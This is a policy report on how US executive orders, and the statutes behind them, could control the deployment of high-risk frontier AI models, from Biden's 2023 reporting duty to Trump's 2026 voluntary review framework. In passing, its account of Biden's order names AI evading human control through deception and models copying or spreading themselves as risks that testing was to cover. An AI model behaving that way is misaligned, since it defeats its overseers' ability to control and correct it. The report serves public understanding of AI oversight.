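# Executive orders as instruments for controlling the deployment of high-risk AI models

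## What is an executive order, and what would it mean to control a model's deployment?

An executive order is a written instruction from the president of the United States to federal agencies. George Washington issued one of the first when he asked the heads of his departments for a clear account of their affairs. Later presidents have used orders for matters ranging from the routine, such as setting up advisory committees, to the major, such as barring racial discrimination in the armed forces. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from the Congressional Research Service, finds no general definition of an executive order in the Constitution or in any statute. It also finds no statute that gives the president a general power to issue one, but lawyers accept that power as part of the office.

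Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on artificial intelligence in October 2023, and Donald Trump signed a narrower one in June 2026. Both dealt in part with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Executive orders are attractive because they are fast. A president can sign one as soon as the draft is ready, while a bill has to pass both houses of Congress. Whether an order binds the company that built a model depends on the law the president relies on to issue it.

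### Orders, statutes, rules and memoranda

A statute passed by Congress can bind private people and companies directly, while an executive order is addressed to officials. To give an order legal force beyond those officials, the president must draw on a power from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Richards notes that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. Orders that rely on it often concern foreign relations or the military.

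Two executive orders aimed at private industry differed in their legal basis. In April 2020, President Trump wanted meat-packing plants to stay open through the pandemic. The Defense Production Act already allowed a president to allocate materials and facilities for national defence, so he found that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria and delegated the powers to the Secretary of Agriculture. In April 1952, President Truman faced a steel strike during the Korean War and ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized this. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional.

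An order restricting an AI model would work the same way as the meat order. The president tells an agency to act. The agency finds a statute that lets it, for example, demand records or control an export, and uses it to issue a demand or licence requirement that the developer must obey. Where no statute fits, the president can still change how the government itself behaves, including what it buys, which crimes its prosecutors prioritise, and which developers it invites to share models for testing, though developers can decline.

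Agencies also make rules, which bind the public as statutes do. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a draft and take comments before it issues a rule, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency skips these steps. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that courts cannot review the president's actions directly under the act. Executive orders have their own drafting procedure, which John F. Kennedy laid down in 1962 and which sends a draft through the budget office and the Attorney General, but ignoring it has no legal consequence. A president can therefore sign an order quickly, though agencies may take longer to act on it. A company that objects will ordinarily sue the officials who carry the order out.

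A presidential memorandum differs from an executive order mostly in its title. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that the two have the same legal effect, and a memorandum, like an order, is invalid if the president lacks the legal authority for it. The practical difference is that an order with general legal effect must be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, whereas a memorandum is published there only if the president decides that it has such effect. Three days after his June 2026 order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, on giving national security staff access to frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the memorandum as a companion to the order.

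A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on powers it delegated, but it would usually need enough votes to override a veto. According to one study that Richards cites, Congress has modified fewer than 4% of orders. Congress can also write an order's terms into a statute, which a later president can't revoke by executive order.

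### Three ways to deploy a model

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Deploying a model means letting others use it, and what a government can restrict depends largely on who holds the weights afterwards.

Most frontier models run on servers that the developer owns or rents. Users send text and receive answers, while the weights stay on those servers. A government with the legal power to do so could control when access opens, who gets it, what the model will do for them, and whether the company may offer the model at all. It could also impose restrictions after release. When the government required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to one of them in June 2026, the company could comply because it still controlled the model.

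A developer can also offer a model only to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than fifty organisations under the programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The technique is usually the same as for a public service, but with fewer customers. Several companies can still sell access, as they did here, where participants could reach the model through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer can give different customers different functions too. In October 2026 Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security professionals, who get advanced cyber capabilities with fewer of the automatic filters that block dangerous requests.

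The third way is to publish the weights, which lets anyone with adequate hardware download, run, copy and retrain the model. Filters on the developer's servers don't affect these copies, and users can train away the refusals that the developer trained in. The developer can no longer control who uses the model or which functions are available, and nobody can in practice recall the copies. A government can therefore control only whether and when the weights are released, and it has to decide both beforehand. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), took some account of how weak safeguards can be. Its definition of a dangerous model included models that someone "could easily" modify to become dangerous, even if they came with technical safeguards.

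A developer's use of a model inside its own offices is none of these, and a control on deployment alone would not touch it.

### The dangers that orders have named

The 2023 definition gave three examples of a serious risk to security: making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. The 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much narrower. It defines a class of "covered frontier models" by cyber capability alone, so a model that gave real help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

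Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, explains much of that narrowing. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it could be used to attack other people's software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in the Firefox browser. The company's previous best model had turned them into exploits (working methods of using the flaws) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning.

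The developers had not set out to build a hacking tool. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which makes it harder for regulators to restrict dangerous models without also restricting ordinary ones. They argued for a limited release because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, and giving it first to the companies and volunteers who maintain critical software would let them make repairs before similar models became widely available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later named the model's ability to build exploits and chain them into complete attacks as a primary reason for the limited release.

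Anthropic was describing its own product, so outside tests carry more weight. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, tested the model on a simulated corporate network where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

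Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit flaws. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because discoveries and spending on the search both surged in April and May, and in the heavily audited curl library the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still rejected the claim that the model was overhyped, arguing that if everyone had such a model, defenders would have to patch far faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

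No law had obliged Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and a rival with a similar model could have sold it to anyone. That seems to have made officials in Washington pay closer attention. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting of bank executives about Mythos. By early May the White House was weighing an executive order. Mythos may have hastened the plan more than it inspired it, since a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said the work began before Mythos was released.

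### The agencies

An executive order needs agencies to carry it out, and six come up repeatedly. Three are in the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the department's measurement and standards agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that began as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates AI models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, so it routinely tells companies what they need a licence to send abroad.

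The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency. Under the 2026 order, its director decides which models count as covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini contrasts this with giving the job to a civilian regulator or standards body. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure protect theirs. The order assigns the Treasury, the finance ministry, to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

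### Four degrees of control

Proposals to "vet" or "review" models before release can mean very different things. The table sorts them by what the developer must do and whether it may release the model if the government objects.

| Degree of control | What the developer must do | May it release over an objection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary sharing | Nothing; it may offer the government early access | Yes |
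| Compulsory reporting | Give the government specified information about the model | Yes |
| Compulsory testing | Submit the model to specified tests before release | Yes, unless some other law forbids it |
| Approval before release | Wait for the government's permission | No |

CAISI's agreements provide for voluntary sharing, as does the framework in the 2026 order, under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Biden's order went somewhat further, requiring reports from the developers of the largest models. Compulsory testing has so far appeared mainly in bills, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, that bill would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

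Requiring approval before release reverses the default, so a developer that hears nothing from the government has to keep waiting. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested something like this in May 2026 when he spoke of releasing models once developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, described a push by other officials for a weaker system, which would give the government first access to new models but no power to block them. Whether this meant voluntary sharing or compulsory testing would depend on whether developers could refuse, which news reports of the time did not always make clear.

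The order that Trump signed in June goes no further than voluntary sharing. Its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the release of new models. This limit applies only to that section, and elsewhere the order leaves intact whatever authority agencies already hold by law, including any statutory power to stop a release.

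## What have presidents ordered so far?

Neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump has signed an executive order that requires developers to get government permission before releasing an AI model. Trump's first-term orders on AI, in 2019 and 2020, dealt with research and the government's own use of AI. Biden's October 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from the companies building the largest models. Trump's June 2026 order invites companies to share their models with the government but does not require them to do anything.

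### The reporting duty in Biden's order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covers subjects from immigration to civil rights. Section 4.2, the part that matters for deployment, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to perform them well. The section cited the Defense Production Act as its legal authority, as Trump's meat-packing order had in 2020.

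A company had to tell the government about any current or planned training and how it was protecting that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the finished weights and how it guarded them. The most sensitive information it had to hand over was the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The company had to explain what it had done in response to those results.

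NIST was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies that had already tested their models had to report any results on four subjects: whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself.

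The order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for danger, because nobody can test a model before it exists. People still dispute that choice. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

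Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, but real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum and would probably take a month or more. From the reports, the government could see which companies were able to train a reportable model, even if they had not yet declared one.

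Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. This part of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

Section 4.2 required companies to report on their models but did not restrict releases. A company whose tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon had to report the result, but nothing in the section stopped it from selling the model the same day. The section set no waiting period and gave the Secretary no power to object. Officials alarmed by a report would have had to persuade the company to hold back or find another law to use against it.

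The order was even more cautious about open-weight models, whose release cannot be reversed. It asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report. The department's telecommunications agency reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

### The rule Commerce proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from individual companies developing the most powerful AI systems. Commerce's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ran a pilot survey that year, and in September 2024 it published a draft rule that would make the reporting routine.

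Under the draft, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would apply to acquiring a large cluster, and BIS raised the networking speed in that definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS would then send the company questions on the subjects listed in Biden's order, with answers due in 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies.

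Commerce issued the draft rule more than ten months after Biden signed the order and had not made it final when he left office. The department received reports in the meantime, but it never had a standing rule setting out in advance what every developer had to file and when.

### Revocation, and a year and a half without controls

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, along with dozens of others, on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

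The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. If the Act allowed the Commerce Department to demand reports in 2024, it still did in 2025, but the president no longer wanted them. A duty created by executive order therefore depends on the sitting president's support, even where the underlying statute is permanent.

The orders that followed moved away from controls. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists two from 2025. The July order stopped federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases", which limited what the government could buy. The December order aimed to reduce the costs of complying with differing state AI laws. Neither restricted what a developer could release to the public.

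### How 90 days became 30

By May 2026, after Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, the White House had drafted an order that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 90 days before other partners received them. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, some industry officials pushed for 14 days instead. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that they argued the longer period would slow product releases. Delay matters because a lead over rivals lasts months in this industry. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, and a 90-day review would have taken three of those months.

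Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the signing that day. He said America was ahead in AI and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The evidence on who changed his mind is weaker. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, cites CBS News and Axios as reporting that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied him directly, but labels the report unconfirmed.

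The same website says the May draft called for a *mandatory* 90-day review, but the review was probably voluntary. Politico published a leaked copy of the draft on 22 May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to it. BGR noted only two significant changes between them. A shift from mandatory to voluntary review would have been larger than either, and a careful reader would hardly have missed it.

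One of those changes was the cut from 90 days to 30. The other added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the framework's drafters must consult, but did not put Commerce in charge. CAISI is part of Commerce and already had testing agreements with the main developers, so the May draft would have set up a second testing programme without a formal role for the department that ran the first.

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described it as more favourable to industry than the earlier version. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays a report that the National Cyber Director's office briefed leading developers before the signing, and adds that the White House sought their chief executives' participation in the ceremony. King & Spalding's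 *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post denying that the government was overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### Section 3 of the 2026 order, clause by clause

Trump's Executive Order 14409, which takes up three pages of the Federal Register, cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its authority, whereas section 4.2 of Biden's order named the statutes it relied on. Companies may decline to join the framework in Trump's order, so it hardly needs a more specific legal basis. The order's main provisions on frontier models are in section 3, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

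The first, in section 3(a), was to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The wording leaves it unclear whether the NSA director only sets the general threshold or also rules on each model. Either way, the director has great influence, because whoever judges a particular model has to apply the director's threshold.

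Before training a model, a developer could calculate whether it would pass Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, but nobody outside the government can work out whether a model will meet this test, because the benchmark is classified. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it gives no company a right to see them, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA set the threshold sensibly.

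Section 3(b) partly addresses this by calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model, under agreed protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They could work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that these partners can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

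Many press accounts have misreported the timing of that access. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes government previews before models "are released to the public". The order sets the period at up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and the first to get access, followed by the other partners and then the public.

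Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, 30 days before those partners and three months before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, as the order is commonly misread, the government would get access on 1 November, a month after the partners. The order's sequence makes more sense if the aim is to let officials examine a model before anyone else outside the developer has it. But if a developer skips the partner stage and releases the model directly to the public, the order provides no date from which to count the 30 days.

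The government's access is limited to 30 days, and officials cannot extend it even if they find something alarming near the end. The developer picks the release date and does not have to wait out the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service said the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also warned that a government collection of sensitive details about frontier models could attract thieves.

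The order also tries to widen access to powerful models. Section 2 tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. This makes misuse riskier for the offender but imposes no duty on the model's developer.

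### Does section 3(c) ban licensing?

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" compulsory licences, permits or advance clearance for building a new AI model or making it available to others. Officials who want to require licences therefore can't cite section 3 as the source of that power, but the clause does not stop them from relying on a statute. Some law firms have read it as a ban on licensing AI models, which goes further than its wording.

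Section 5 supports this narrower reading, because it provides that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Suppose that Commerce has the power under export-control law to require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to a certain model. If section 3(c) banned licensing, it would remove that power, which section 5 forbids. The two sections are consistent only if section 3(c) denies a new licensing power without removing existing ones.

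The order uses "shall" throughout to give officials commands. It would have been simple to add that no agency shall require a licence for the release of an AI model, but the order contains no such ban. Even if it did, a company could not enforce the ban, because section 5(c) denies everyone a right to sue the government on the basis of the order.

The law firms' view has some merit as a prediction. In Section 1, the president refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and describes a policy of working with industry, so an agency head who announced a general licensing scheme the following week would have been defying his evident wishes. But that restraint is political and lasts only as long as the president wants it to. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend access to a model already on the market, which it could not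 have done if the order had cancelled its existing powers.

Section 3(c) gives up very little legal power. Section 3 names no statute, so even without this disclaimer it could not have created a binding licence requirement by itself. The clause does reassure developers that agencies will not use the voluntary framework as an excuse to start demanding permits.

### The August framework

The deadline for the framework was Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the work "was complete by the deadline", but would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On Tuesday 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia.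 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people the White House briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest account, and Nolan's own source confirmed some of it. The table compares those reports with the text of the order.

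| | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those past a threshold of cyber capability that the NSA director determines | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | No distinction between open and closed | Excluded, with a statement that nothing restricts open models after release |
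| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release, on a version as close to launch as possible |
| Reviewers | The federal government, without further detail | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Protections | Confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |

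If the reports are right, the framework departs from the order in at least two ways. The phrase "national security risks" is broader than cyber capability and could cover a model that helps with biological weapons. The framework also leaves terms undefined, so it is unclear how much the NSA's threshold matters. The classified benchmark may define those terms, but only people with access to it can check.

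The framework's reported exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release is worth most for these models. Nolan notes that the open models that worry Washington most come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies probably wouldn't have volunteered their models to the NSA anyway, so in practice the exclusion affects American developers of open models. Some of them fear it will hurt their business, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

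The limit on employees' access could be important. Nolan interprets it as restricting how the developer's own staff could use the model during the review, though Axios' wording does not make clear whose employees it means. If that interpretation is right, the limit would be a partial exception to most proposals for controlling deployment, which ignore how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

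The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order required it to classify the benchmarking process but did not classify the framework or require its publication, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out. The official told Axios that the White House did not need to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Companies not invited to the August meeting did not know whether their models might be covered. It was also unclear which partners would get early access and whether they could include foreign governments.

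Critics objected for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that safety rules can't work if only the companies they apply to know what they are. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a frontier AI bill, wanted the job in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's.

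The public evidence does not fully support Thierer's charge. Unlike Biden's order, Trump's does not compel companies to report, and no developer is publicly known to have suffered for refusing to join the framework. But secrecy makes the charge difficult to rebut. If officials did pressure a company to delay a model, its rivals and Congress would have no published standard to compare the decision with.

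CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

### Memorandum 11

National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, the June order's companion, concerns the government as a customer and covers national security staff's access to frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service, systems that national security agencies adopt are supposed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under the memorandum, the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA are also to work with companies to secure data centres and advanced AI technology, for example by sharing information or testing defences together.

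Better data-centre security indirectly affects deployment. A government that wants to limit who can use a model depends on the developer to keep the weights from being stolen, because a thief could use the model much as if it had been openly released. But according to the Congressional Research Service, nothing in the memorandum restricts what a company may sell.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

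Trump signed his next order on AI, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives the order's number as 14434. Compton (*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026) distinguishes the order from an accord that technology companies signed the same day.

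The order defines "Super Intelligence" (SI) as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, so the term could cover a simple program for sorting job applications as well as a frontier model. This is unrelated to the usual meaning of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the rest of the order applies only as far as the law allows.

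Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. A president can change the words that agencies use in their letters, but only Congress can amend the statutory definition. Amending it could have legal consequences, because the new wording could widen or narrow the reach of any law that relies on the definition. The deadline passed on 28 November, and no draft appears to have become public by early December.

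On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It is unclear whether Trump set it up through a signed order. No executive order on AI seems to have followed by early December 2026.

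## Which existing laws could give an order the power to stop a release?

No American statute lets a president ban an AI model simply because it is dangerous. An order to stop a release would have to rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes, such as supplying the army or imposing sanctions on foreign governments. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey from July 2024, reviewed the candidate laws and concluded that together they could not support a full licensing system for frontier models. Several could still support a narrower measure against one company or one kind of customer.

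Suppose a US company has built a model that can break into well-defended networks. It keeps the weights on its own servers in the United States and plans to sell access only to customers there. The president wants to stop the sale. Many of the government's strongest economic powers depend on a foreign buyer, seller or destination, and this sale seems to have none.

### The Defense Production Act: contracts

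Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to get military supplies from private industry during the Korean War. The act originally had seven parts, called titles. Congress let four expire in 1953, including those that allowed the government to requisition property and set prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The surviving titles cover government contracts (Title I), subsidies and purchases (Title III), and various other powers, including gathering information (Title VII).

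The president can use the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency, but only to serve the "national defense". The statutory definition, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University quotes, extends to energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. A model that could attack banks and power grids probably falls within it. It is less clear what the act would let the president do about such a model.

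Title I of the Defense Production Act contains a routine power and a much broader one. The routine power lets the government move its own order to the front of a company's queue. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that an AI company would have to serve the government first, with the same product everyone else gets. The broader power lets the president make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. The government used this power in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, but has barely used it since. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies under Trump and Biden during the pandemic as a use of these powers, while the Institute for Law & AI finds that Biden never invoked allocation.

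A president who wanted to use the DPA to ban a model would probably start with its allocation power. The president would argue that access to a model is a service, so the government can allocate it only to its own agencies and a few approved defenders. The Institute for Law & AI describes two related schemes, in which the government could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet its licensing conditions or order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The institute calls this approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and considers it unlikely.

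The main objection is that the act exists to secure resources for the country and gives no power to keep products off the market. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, applies this to AI, arguing that the president would struggle to find a clear basis in the act for compulsory vetting of a model with little direct connection to a specific defence effort.

This objection is strong against a ban. The familiar uses of Title I, such as those for copper and face masks, moved goods towards a national need, whereas a ban would keep a product from willing buyers. Section 101(b) of the act also forbids the president to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The model in the example is not scarce, since the company can serve more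 customers by renting more servers. Government lawyers could reply that section 101(b) limits only control over materials and that online access is a service, but they would still have to persuade a court that a law about production lets the president suppress a product.

The best-known threat to use Title I against an AI developer was meant to loosen restrictions on a model. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the act unless Anthropic dropped its contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the government had a better case for making Anthropic change its contract terms than for making it retrain the model, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

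In the example, the government could use Title I to demand early service once the model was on sale. It could perhaps also make the company accept a contract under which officials test the model. Neither measure would stop the company from selling to others. Before the release, the company could also answer that it does not yet supply the product.

### The Defense Production Act: information

Title VII offers a firmer basis for reporting requirements. Section 705 allows the president to demand information and reports, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony, by regulation, subpoena or other means. Congress clarified in 2003 that the section also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

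Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The section also restricts publication of information that companies provide in confidence. It requires no foreign connection, so it covers the company in the example.

Biden's reporting duty seems to have rested mainly on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Critics again objected that the act is about production, but the objection is weaker here because Congress expressly gave the president a power to collect information. The Institute for Law & AI considered the objection legally dubious, though it found Biden's use of the power unusual. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, whereas Biden wanted ongoing reports.

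Section 705 is a doubtful basis for compulsory testing. Officials might argue that the power to inspect "property" lets them examine a model, but the section does not expressly let them require a company to run new tests. It also gives them no power to forbid a sale. The company in the example would have to tell the government how well its model attacks networks, but could then start selling it.

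Section 708, also in Title VII, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. Competing developers could agree to hold back models with certain hacking abilities without fearing that a court would treat them as an illegal cartel. However, a developer that refused to join the agreement could still sell such models.

### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

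Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They were in force in early December 2026 but were due to expire on 11 December. Congress has lately renewed them for months at a time, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension in December 2025 that moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. The text of a later stopgap spending bill in the Congressional Record (2026) changes the date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the bill became law in early September.

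No later extension of the Defense Production Act (DPA) appears to have passed by early December. A pending bill would renew the act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

A lapse would affect some of the act's powers more than others. Agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though existing ones would continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone in *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Under section 705, the power to demand information lasts for two years after the act ends. But the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from the expiry date, so a company might contest a demand made after a lapse. The list does include section 708, which covers voluntary agreements.

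An order that relied on Title I could therefore lose its legal basis because Congress missed a deadline, even if the president still wanted to enforce it.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the usual basis for American economic sanctions. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest.

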